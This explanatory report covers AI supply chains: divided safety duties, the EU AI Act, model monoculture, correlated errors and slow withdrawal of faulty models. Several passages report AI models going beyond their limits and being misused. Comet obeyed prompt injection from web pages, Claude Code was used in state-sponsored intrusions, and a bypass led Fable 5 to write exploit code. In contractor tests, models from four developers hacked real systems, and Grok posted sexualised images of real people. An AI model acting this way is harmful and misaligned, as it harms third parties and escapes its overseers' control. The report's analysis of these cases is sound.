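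In this chain, OpenAI trains the model, HubSpot builds the software, and the customer designs the agent. HubSpot can't anticipate everything customers will do with its software, and customers can't inspect how the model works. When each firm leaves a safeguard to another, the product may end up without it. The index found this pattern at several companies whose tools let customers build agents. These companies offered optional guardrails and gave little information about any built-in ones.

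Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, gives its model much more freedom. It carries out requests with little opportunity for the user to intervene. In 2025, security researchers found that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as a command, and that a specially written link could extract data from services connected to the browser. Perplexity has published research on reducing such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet and no outside testing arranged by the company.

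The vulnerability in Perplexity's Comet browser came from the underlying model's difficulty in separating commands from content and from Perplexity's decision to let the model act on the open web. Neither would have done as much harm alone. The outside researchers who found the vulnerability did part of Perplexity's testing for it, which was possible because anyone can use Comet. They would find it much harder to examine an agent inside a company's private systems.

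### What each firm can and can't see

Reed and colleagues describe deployers as often smaller and less technically capable than developers, even though deployers adapt the model for the situations in which harm occurs. Even a capable deployer may lack information it needs. Hopkins and colleagues represent the AI supply chain as a network of models and datasets, and point out that a firm usually knows its direct suppliers but not how those suppliers depend on one another.

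A hospital software company might retrain a base model on a dataset it has bought, without knowing that the dataset overlaps with the base model's training data. The retrained model could then be overconfident about cases like those in the overlap, and the company wouldn't know to check for this. If the company also tested the model on part of that dataset, the results would overstate how well the model performs on new patients.

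Information can also become less accurate as firms pass it on. Hopkins and colleagues show this with a hiring tool that depends on other companies' models. An employer wants to tell an applicant how much each part of her application affected the result, but it can examine only its own model and must combine its suppliers' explanations for the rest.

Suppose a supplier's résumé reader adds 2 points to a skill score for each year of experience, and the employer's model adds 3 points to the final rating for each skill point. Each year of experience then adds 2 × 3 = 6 points to the final rating. If both estimates are 10% too high, the combined figure is 21% too high. With five models in a row, each 10% too high, it would be 61% too high.

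In practice the errors are partly random, so some cancel out. For a single line of *d* models, the researchers prove that the expected squared error of the final explanation is at most

*C*^(*d*−1) × *E* + *K* × (1 + *C* + … + *C*^(*d*−2))

where *E* is the expected squared error of the explanation for the first model in the line. *C* and *K* depend on the size of the errors that firms add and on how strongly the models react to their inputs. When *C* is above 1, the limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain. With *C* at 2 and both *E* and *K* at 1, it is 3 for two models and 31 for five. The proof assumes that each firm's errors are independent of everything earlier in the chain.

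The researchers then simulated supply chains of different lengths and widths, using small neural networks and artificial data. They compared the combined explanations with ones made by someone with access to the whole chain. The two differed more as chains grew longer and as each model relied on more suppliers. A rejected applicant who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more about her application to get a different result.

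Real hiring tools are more complicated than these networks, so the size of the effect may differ. A deployer could avoid some of the error by querying its suppliers' models directly, but each explanation typically takes hundreds or thousands of queries, which could multiply the deployer's costs many times over. Asking a chatbot to explain itself is cheaper, but Reed and colleagues warn that its plausible explanation need not reflect how it reached its answer.

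### When the developer doesn't know its customers

A developer may know as little about its model's users as a deployer knows about the model's training. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. These cloud companies bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic.

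Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customer verification varies by access channel, which could limit its ability to keep out malicious users, according to NDTV Profit. It also warns that people may get around its automated filters and monitoring, and that the company could switch these safeguards off by accident. The warnings are not evidence that criminals prefer one channel to another.

The prospectus describes one serious case of misuse. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating Claude Code to try to break into about 30 targets around the world, and the group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the model behind it, so it could probably see more of the group's activity than it could have if another company had built the product and run it in a cloud account.

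When a product is sold through the cloud, the cloud company knows who pays, the deployer knows who uses it, and the developer knows most about how attackers misuse the model. Any of them might miss an attack that would be obvious from their combined information. Sharing that information would help, but customers have good reasons to object, as they did when Anthropic wanted to store their data. The cloud companies also have their own models that compete with Anthropic's, so both sides have another reason to be careful about what they share.

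### When one company controls everything

A company that trains the model, builds the product and runs the service avoids many of these problems. OpenAI does all three for ChatGPT Agent, so it can design the model and the product's safeguards together and see how people use the agent. The agent works in a virtual computer on OpenAI's servers with limited network access, and it asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a purchase. OpenAI tested whether the agent resists users who try to override its rules, whether it makes false statements, and whether it can help with hacking or dangerous weapons.

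ChatGPT Agent also attaches a digital signature to its requests, which lets a website confirm where they came from. It was the only one of the 30 products in the index to do so, and six made their traffic look like an ordinary browser's. A website can use the signature to block the agent or investigate what it did. The signature therefore protects people who neither buy nor sell the product, though it may make the product less convenient.

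A company that controls the whole chain doesn't necessarily use that control well. In January 2026, the developer xAI owned both the Grok chatbot and X, the social network where many people used it. Users asked Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothes. Grok produced many of these images and posted them publicly. Users could make a request with a short reply to somebody's photograph, so the practice spread quickly.

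xAI could see the requests and images on its own network, and no other firm was hiding information from it. It could also change the model, the chatbot or the site's rules. It first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, while other people could still use the separate Grok app. It announced only after further criticism that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing.

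Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations. American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both apps stayed available there that month. The stores were among the few businesses with no ownership stake in the apps that could have restricted them quickly.

xAI had little commercial reason to act before the public reaction, because the harm fell on the people in the photographs and not on the users. An independent social network would have wanted to please the same users, but it could have refused to offer the feature or switched to another supplier's model. When separate firms supply and deploy a model, information is lost between them, but more than one firm has the chance to refuse a feature.

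### Who has which duties under the EU's AI Act?

The EU's AI Act assigns safety duties to several firms in the chain. Reed and colleagues point out that its terms can be confusing. The Act calls a developer a "provider" and an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a "deployer". A business that builds a product on another company's model and sells it under its own name is normally the provider of that product.

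| Role under the Act | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | A company that trains a large language model | Document the model and inform firms that build on it about its abilities and limits; assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models |
| Provider of a high-risk system | A company that sells a hiring tool | Manage risks, test the system, allow for human oversight and write instructions |
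| Firm that substantially changes a high-risk system or gives another system a high-risk purpose | A recruiter that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants | Take on the duties of a high-risk provider |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | A bank that uses the hiring tool | Follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and report serious incidents |

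The duties for general-purpose models already apply, but most of those for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Act sets maximum fines partly as a share of worldwide turnover, so the maximum for a large developer could be far higher than the fixed penalties in Illinois.

Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that holding a company accountable is coherent only if it has both knowledge and control. By that standard, much of the Act's division of duties makes sense. The developer has to describe the model, which it knows best, and the bank has to monitor how the tool performs on its own applicants. The duty to inform firms further down the chain also addresses the commercial secrecy that can keep warnings from reaching them.

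It works less well for risks that no firm knows about. A developer can't warn a pharmacy about a fault that appears only when the model is combined with the pharmacy's own instructions. The Act's definition of high risk also leaves out many ordinary products. A travel agency's chatbot, for example, would mainly have to make clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI system. Even this duty would change some companies' practice, since Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure for 21 of their 30 products. Sellers of business agents generally left disclosure to their customers.

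Retraining creates another gap. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses a large share of the computing power used in the original training. This spares small businesses from documenting a model they barely changed. But a firm can weaken a model's safeguards with far less computing power, and it may take on few new duties by doing so unless its product counts as high-risk.

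The mismatch is worst for explanations. The Act will entitle people to get an explanation of certain high-risk decisions from the deployer, often the firm that knows least about how the models work. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that lawmakers who require explanations must either limit the depth and width of the supply chain or require every supplier's explanation to be more accurate as the chain grows. The second option would put more of the work on the companies that can examine the models.

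Reed and colleagues propose a similar division of responsibility for regulation in general. The business that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible, but its suppliers would also be held to account according to what each contributed to the risk, what it knew and what it could have prevented. For example, a bank would still be responsible for rejecting a job applicant unfairly, but the seller of its hiring tool would share that responsibility if it had known about the fault and not disclosed it.

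## What happens when many products depend on the same model?

A job applicant whom one bank's hiring tool unfairly rejects can apply to another bank, but that helps her much less if the other bank uses the same tool. Researchers call a market a monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on very similar ones. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. The count of harmful events does not reflect this danger because it leaves out when failures happen and whether the same people suffer them.

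### The same average with a much worst-case month

Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance that their AI product fails in a given month. On average, one product fails per month, whether the firms use 100 unrelated models or all use the same one. With unrelated models, the chance that ten or more products fail in the same month is about 1 in 13 million. If all the firms share a model that fails for everyone or for no one, that chance is 1%, because all 100 products fail whenever the model does.

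The variance measures how far the monthly number of failures tends to stray from its average:

variance = *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of firms, *p* is each firm's chance of failure, and *r* is the correlation between any two firms' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and gives a typical distance from the average.

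| Correlation *r* | Variance | Standard deviation | Chance of a month with no failures | Chance of ten or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 37% | 1 in 13 million |
| 0.3 | 30.4 | 5.5 | 55% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 99 | 9.9 | 99% | 1% |

(Correlation alone doesn't fix the last two columns. The middle row assumes that all the firms share one fate in 30% of months and fail independently in the rest.)

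A monoculture therefore has no failures 99% of the time, which makes it look safer in most months. Anyone who judged it by a few years without a failure could easily conclude it was the better arrangement.

Clustering matters most when each failure does more damage because others happen at the same time. Suppose the firms are hospitals, and neighbouring hospitals can take over the work of up to five at once. If failures are independent, one hospital goes without cover about every 135 years on average. If all the hospitals share a model, 95 of them go without cover about once every eight years. If the failures were wrong shop opening hours, clustering would hardly matter to customers, although an insurer might still worry about 100 claims in one month.

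### How a better shared model can give worse results

A monoculture can also do damage when nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

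In a hypothetical example, two firms are hiring, and one candidate is worth $100,000 more to either firm than anyone else. A recruiter spots her 60% of the time and otherwise ranks her near the bottom of the list. An algorithm spots her 80% of the time. If each firm uses its own recruiter, the two recruiters make separate mistakes, so one firm may hire her after the other has overlooked her. If both firms use the algorithm and it overlooks her, neither hires her.

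| What the firms use | Chance that one of them hires the star | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two recruiters | 84% | $42,000 each |
| One recruiter, one algorithm | 92% | $36,000 with the recruiter, $56,000 with the algorithm |
| The algorithm for both | 80% | $40,000 each |

Each firm earns more with the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. If the competitor uses a recruiter, the firm earns $56,000 with the algorithm instead of $42,000 with a recruiter. If the competitor uses the algorithm, the firm earns $40,000 instead of $36,000. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm, and each earns $2,000 less than if both had kept their recruiters.

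In this example, that happens only if the algorithm spots the star between 75% and 84% of the time. If it is less accurate, a firm whose competitor has the algorithm does better to keep its recruiter. If it is more accurate, the two firms do better sharing the algorithm than using separate recruiters.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though it leaves them jointly worse off. The proof needs two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that hires last must also do better when the firm before it is less accurate.

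The result depends on one firm being able to benefit from another's mistake. Employers can hire people whom their competitors overlooked, and banks can lend to customers whom other banks wrongly refused. But a travel agency's chatbot can't correct the bad advice that another agency's chatbot gave, so in that case a more accurate shared model simply means fewer errors. The theorem also measures only how valuable the people hired are to employers and leaves out what happens to the applicants.

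### People whom every system rejects

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure how often every decision-maker fails the same applicant, which they call a systemic failure, and compare that with how often it would happen by chance.

Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three wrongly refuse 1 applicant in 1,000. If they use the same model and so make the same mistakes, all three wrongly refuse 1 in 10, which is 100 times as many. If each bank wrongly refused only 1%, sharing a model would multiply the number refused by all three by 10,000. A model's high accuracy can therefore hide a small group of applicants whom every bank wrongly refuses.

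One study tested whether systems that share components fail the same people more often. Sharing training data reliably had this effect on three datasets used in fairness research, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups.

In one study, researchers adapted CLIP, which processes images, and RoBERTa, which processes text, to several tasks. Sharing a base model had mixed effects on shared failures, but training only a small layer on top of the unchanged base model consistently led to more of them than retraining the base model. Both models are old and small by current standards, but the finding is still relevant to deployers because many of them change only a model's instructions, which probably leaves even more of its shared behaviour in place.

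Human recruiters can also agree on whom to reject, and they may share the same prejudices, but to different degrees. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so many applicants could find a fairer employer. A dominant hiring tool could remove that variation. In 2021, about 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on the vendor HireVue.

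### Do different models make different mistakes?

How much a deployer can escape a monoculture by choosing another vendor depends on how often different models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it measured how often both gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

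| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer, expected by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer, average of all pairs | 42% | 60% |
| Change if one company made both models | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Change if both are well above average in accuracy | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

("Well above average" means one standard deviation, and each change holds the other listed factors constant.)

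On Helm, how often two models gave the same wrong answer depended far more on their accuracy than on who made them. A business that replaces one leading model with another may therefore gain less variety than the change of brand suggests, and may have no way to find out. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

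These overlaps weaken a common safeguard, in which a second model checks the first. Suppose two models both get the same 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a business accepts any answer on which they agree. If each question has three wrong options and the models choose among them independently, the business would accept about 17 wrong answers. At Helm's average rate of agreement, it would accept 30. The same problem affects tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that the grader marks shared mistakes as correct, which inflates the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company.

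The measure shows only how alike two models' errors are, not how often both err, so two models can err together less often even as their remaining errors become more alike. Good models may also choose the same wrong answers because those are closer to the truth than the others. The leaderboards test models on exam questions, which differ from most of what deployers ask.

To study hiring more directly, the researchers had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the employers had used one model, 75% would have got none, because every employer would have interviewed the same people. Using different models therefore made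 the employers' choices more varied, but much less varied than independent decisions would have been. Some of the excluded applicants may simply have been unsuited to the job.

In a second simulation, each employer had one vacancy, so it had to look further down its list when its first choice took another job. As Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts, employers that used AI did worst when they all used the same model. They did best with the latest models from several companies, because those models' greater accuracy outweighed the fact that their errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

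The people who got jobs did better under a monoculture, where all employers used the same model, because the highest-ranked applicants received several offers and could choose the employer they liked most. Sending many applications also helped less. Someone who applied for 30 jobs instead of one was about twice as likely to be hired under a monoculture, and about seven times as likely when employers chose at random. A monoculture therefore hurts people whom the model underrates, but it can help those without the time to apply for many jobs.

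### Can a developer build in variety?

If buyers can't get enough variety by switching vendors, a single vendor might provide it by giving each customer a slightly different model. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person.

More data would make it easy to prevent models from all misjudging the same applicant. If one model has a 20% chance of misjudging her, the chance that five models trained on separate datasets would all do so is about 1 in 3,000. But five separate datasets require five times as much data.

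Cohen and colleagues' less demanding method repeats the training on the same data with new random choices each time. It works when the training is "replicable", meaning that the same random choices almost always produce the same model, even from a different sample of data. The particular sample then has little influence, and much of the remaining error comes from the random choices, so each new set of choices gives the applicant another chance. The researchers prove that the probability of every model failing her shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows, provided that any one model is not too likely to fail her.

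Retraining doesn't help an applicant if the data contain nobody like her. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual career history. A sample of 1,000 qualified applicants has a 37% chance of including none of these people, in which case every model trained on it may reject everyone with such a history. The developer needs about 4,600 examples to bring that risk below 1%, and another 2,300 for each further tenfold reduction. The researchers prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid this data requirement.

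The paper's results are mathematical and concern yes-or-no decisions, so they apply more readily to a hiring tool than to a chatbot. Retraining a leading general-purpose model for each customer would be far too expensive, but there might be a market for different versions of a hiring tool. Under Kleinberg and Raghavan's conditions, an employer that hires after a competitor does better with an independent ranking than with a shared one of equal accuracy, so it has a reason to pay for a version its competitor doesn't use.

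### How concentrated is the supply of models?

How far the choice of vendor can spread the risk depends on market shares. Suppose three vendors serve 50%, 30% and 20% of firms. The chance that two firms picked at random share a vendor is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. If each vendor's customers always fail together and different vendors fail independently, the sum is also roughly the average correlation *r* between firms' failures.

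Having three vendors instead of one makes it more likely that a large group of firms will fail together, but much less likely that all of them will. If each vendor independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, the chance that at least 20 of the 100 firms fail together rises from 1% with one vendor to about 3% with three. The chance that all 100 fail together falls from 1% to one in a million.

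The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes through cloud companies seems to have levelled off at almost half after rising steeply. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reports that it was 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first nine months of 2026.

The cloud companies also supply the computers that run Claude. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $269 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft over the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity. A business that buys Claude through Amazon and keeps Google's Gemini as a backup may therefore depend on Google's computers for both. Amazon also has an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic, and Google has at least 6.6%.

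Revenue figures can't show what share of businesses rely on Claude, because a few large customers can account for much of the revenue. Anthropic's five biggest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The index of 30 agent products by Staufer and colleagues is a more direct measure of reliance on particular models. Most of the products in it from companies without their own models ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini, but the index doesn't measure how much people use each product.

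The automation company Zapier polled 500 American executives, and ITPro reports that 47% of their businesses would stop functioning properly if their main AI vendor shut off its service the next day. Zapier sells software that connects different services, so it benefits when businesses worry about relying on one vendor. But even a much lower figure would mean that many firms could be disrupted on the same day.

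### The day Claude Fable 5 disappeared

In June 2026, a US government order affected some products that depended on the same model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model (Fortune, 2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

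The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The Estonian site am.ee reported in *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* that open sessions ended with an error and requests from products built on Fable 5 stopped working. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds also lost access, so buying through a cloud provider gave no protection. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic began to restore Fable 5 the next day.

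The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had gotten the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but if it is correct, switching to another developer's model would have restored a customer's service without reducing the danger that worried the government.

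A second vendor protects a product much better against losing service than against wrong or dangerous answers, because its model may make many of the same mistakes as the first vendor's. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams that had planned for any model to vanish "barely noticed", while everyone else had to scramble.

The damage could have been worse. Fable 5 was only three days old, so few businesses could have rebuilt essential work around it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. An order covering every Claude model, issued after a year of heavy use, would have tested the executives' answers to Zapier's poll.

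### One test contractor behind four developers

Products that run on different models can also fail together because their developers share a supplier. Irregular, a contractor that checks AI models for hacking ability, was involved in the tests in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). OpenAI, Meta and Google also had incidents in Irregular's tests.

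The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* describes Irregular as an Israeli startup with roughly 45 employees. In a typical test, Irregular tells a model that it is in a safe environment and should do whatever is necessary to hack a target. In these cases, a mistake in the settings had left the environment connected to the internet. OpenAI's model looked for a fictional target, found a real website with the same name and hacked it.

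The incidents took place in the spring. The last of the four disclosures came in September, when Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then said all four cases had the same cause and that it had told the developers in late July. Because the developers announced the incidents separately over seven weeks, it first looked to the public as if several developers had lost control of their models, when much of the problem lay with one supplier.

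The models' behaviour also contributed. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the models made the situation worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. He has an incentive to spread the blame, and the models had been told that the exercise was safe. But systems from four competing developers all attacked real targets when given similar instructions, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that different companies' models tend to make similar mistakes.

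The attack on Hugging Face was a separate failure in OpenAI's own test environment, and SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against conflating the two.

A customer who switched from Claude to Gemini would never have known that both had gone through the same faulty test. Even a cautious buyer might not have learned this by asking, because in August Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). But when Irregular corrected the settings, it fixed the problem for every developer that used them.

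### When sharing a model is safer

Large AI developers have the same advantage. As in Tsoy's model, safety work is worth more to a developer with many customers, so a large developer can afford more of it. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch. It also spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards, with help from government bodies and private testers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Ten small developers splitting the same revenue would each struggle to do as much.

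A repair to a shared hosted model reaches everyone who uses it, just as a fault does. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Every user of Fable 5 got that protection without having to do anything, but they also got the filter's main defect, which is that it blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Whether a shared model is safer overall depends on how much more reliable it is and how well others can cope with a cluster of failures. In the earlier example, the 100 hospitals could be supplied by ten vendors, each serving ten hospitals and having a 1% chance of failing in a month, or by a single vendor. The table shows how reliable the single vendor would have to be to leave no more hospitals without cover, on average, than the ten vendors would.

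| Hospitals that neighbours can cover at once | Average without cover per month, ten vendors | Highest acceptable failure rate for a single vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.55% |
| 20 | 0.0012 | 0.0014% |

If nobody can step in, only the average number of failures matters, so the single vendor is the better choice as soon as it is slightly more reliable than the ten. If neighbours can cover five hospitals, the single vendor has to fail about half as often as the ten to be the better choice. If they can cover 20, it has to be almost 700 times as reliable, because the neighbours could nearly always absorb the ten vendors' failures.

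A large developer could plausibly halve its failure rate by spending more on safeguards, but a 700-fold improvement is hard to imagine. The case for using a variety of models is therefore strongest where firms can stand in for one another, as hospitals, banks and employers often can. If all 100 hospitals lose the same model on the same day, however, they cannot count on one another for help. A fallback that each hospital keeps for itself, such as a manual procedure or another vendor's model that staff have already tested, can still work.

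## How quickly can a faulty model be corrected or withdrawn?

In the wrong-dose example, the harm stopped on the tenth day because someone fixed the fault for everyone at once. Real fixes usually reach users at different times. A developer may update the model in its own app overnight while other companies' products run the old version for months, and a downloaded copy may never be updated.

Suppose the developer repairs the model on day ten, but a tenth of its use stays on the old version for another 180 days. The 50 wrong doses a day then fall to five, and the total rises from 500 to 1,400, so most of them occur after the developer has fixed the fault.

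### Who has to act

| How the model reaches users | Who must act | Who can refuse or delay | What may stay in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | The developer | Nobody else, though users can protest | Older models the developer chooses to keep |
| Direct connection to a deployer's software | The developer, and often the deployer | Deployers that rely on a fixed version | Old versions until the developer shuts them down |
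| Cloud company | The developer, the cloud company and often the deployer | The cloud company and its customers | Old versions until the cloud company's own shutdown date |
| Downloaded weights | Everyone who runs a copy | Anyone who runs a copy | Every copy |

Repair is simplest in the developer's own app. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o after the flattery episode. When it retires a model from ChatGPT, it automatically moves users' conversations to a newer one, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. It does the same with GPTs, the specialised chatbots that customers set up inside ChatGPT. Business customers can switch some older models back on for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

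Other companies' software usually reaches a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs send requests automatically. Requesting a particular dated version protects the deployer from the unexpected changes that Hopkins and colleagues warn about, but any faults in that version remain. If the pharmacy chain's chatbot uses the version with the dosing error, a corrected version won't help customers until the chain switches or the developer shuts the old one down.

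OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model in its API, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to move faster. The notice makes sense for a model that is only old, because deployers need time to test a replacement. But it also allows a model with a fault that OpenAI considers tolerable to stay in use for half a year. For example, OpenAI scheduled its o3 model to leave ChatGPT on August 26, 2026, but to stay in the API until December 11.

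Shutdown dates can also change. An OpenAI email that someone posted on the company's forum as *Deprecation notice* gave July 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for one version of a speech model. By November, OpenAI listed the same version for shutdown in January 2027. OpenAI also says that some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity.

Some deployers keep an old version because they have forgotten about it. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a blog post for people who run websites, points out that many plug-ins store the choice of model as a setting. A chatbot installed in 2024 may therefore still request GPT-4o mini. Its owner might never hear of a corrected version but would notice a shutdown, because the chatbot would stop working. OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, reasons before it answers by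 default, which can slow replies and break older plug-in code.

Shutting down a model can also undo a customer's repairs to it. Suppose a travel agency has retrained its own version of a hosted OpenAI model to correct errors about cancellations. OpenAI retires such versions along with the base model, so the agency would have to repeat the work on a newer one. That may be difficult, because OpenAI will stop accepting new self-service retraining jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027.

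Cloud companies can set their own dates for retiring a model. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure cloud retire the same models on separate schedules, according to the blog of Private DevOps, a technology firm. Microsoft also retires retrained models on a different schedule from their base models. A deployer that follows only the developer's announcements could miss the date that applies to it, and a version the developer has withdrawn might still run in the cloud. However, a government order can end all hosted access to a model on the same day, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed.

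### Why a company might sell first and fix later

A company may release a product with more faults if it can repair them cheaply later. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003; journal version 2006) models a software company that can release early with more faults or later with fewer, and can invest in patches to correct faults after release. Once the company has written a patch, it can copy it to every customer at almost no extra cost, so the cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows.

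Suppose a company could remove a fault by delaying a product's release for a month, but would lose $20 per customer in sales. If it sells now, it loses $5 per customer in goodwill and spends $1 million to write a patch. A company that sells a physical product would lose the same goodwill but would have to repair each copy separately, at $30 apiece.

| Seller's cost (invented numbers) | 10,000 customers | 1 million customers |
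|---|---|---|
| Wait a month and remove the fault | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Sell now and patch every copy | $1.05 million | $6 million |
| Sell now and repair each copy separately | $350,000 | $35 million |

The software company should wait if it has 10,000 customers and sell now if it has a million, and the choice changes at about 67,000. The seller of the physical product should wait in both cases, because all its costs grow in proportion to the number of customers. A developer with hundreds of millions of users has a particularly strong reason to release early.

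Releasing a faulty product early can leave buyers better off. If a month's use is worth $10 more to a customer than she pays for it, and the fault costs her $3, she gains by getting the product a month early. Arora and colleagues conclude that a monopolist releases later, and with fewer faults, than would be best for society. A monopolist typically charges a high price and serves fewer people, so it has less reason to release early.

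In a model of two competing companies, the one whose product offers customers more value always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more faults at release, but the company invests more in repairing them.

The balance changes when a fault is rare and severe. Suppose one customer in a million loses $20 million during the extra month. The average loss is $20 per customer, more than the $10 each gains from having the product early. If the victims are people who aren't customers, the company may not lose any goodwill, and it has even more reason to sell now.

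A hosted AI model is more like software the seller runs for its customers than software they install themselves. *Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015) compares the two arrangements. In the paper's model, a seller that runs the software releases it earlier, with more defects, and repairs a smaller share of them, even though it bears more of the cost of defects. The number of defects left after repairs may still be lower than would be efficient for society.

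Early release also turns users into testers. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, assume that people find faults at a rate proportional to the number still hidden:

faults found per day = *β* × (*B* − *D*)

Here *B* is the total number of faults, *D* is the number found so far, and *β* measures how quickly people find them. Before release, *β* depends on the company's testers, and afterwards on how many people use the product and how many of them report errors. If testers find 1% of the remaining faults each day, they will have found 26% after 30 days. If users find 5% a day, they will have found 79% in the same period, but they will also have suffered from the faults.

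August and Niculescu cite Microsoft's claim that, in one major update, error reports helped it deal with 29% of the errors involving Windows XP and programs running on it. In some of their cases, though, a company should release later rather than earlier when users report more errors.

### Why an AI model is harder to patch

Software can often detect a crash and report it automatically. But an AI model's answer that gives the wrong drug dose looks like any other answer, and users may rate a flattering answer highly. Early release therefore helps a developer find the faults that users recognise, but many of the most worrying faults will stay hidden.

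Repairing a model is also less predictable than repairing ordinary software. An engineer can often correct a particular piece of code, but retraining a model to remove one behaviour may change others. Suppose a retrained model never gives the wrong dose but has a new fault that appears once in two million uses. Testers would need about six million realistic questions for a 95% chance of seeing it. At the earlier rate of 10,000 questions a day, the test would take 600 days, and another 30,000 wrong doses would get through in that time.

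A developer would reasonably release a repair long before ruling out new faults. It could avoid retraining by restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did when ChatGPT became too flattering, but only if the earlier version is free of the fault. It could also add a filter, although Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocked more harmless requests.

Fixing a model can't undo a poisoning or recover a stolen file, so developers who count on later fixes take a bigger risk with a medical chatbot or an autonomous agent than with a program that sometimes crashes.

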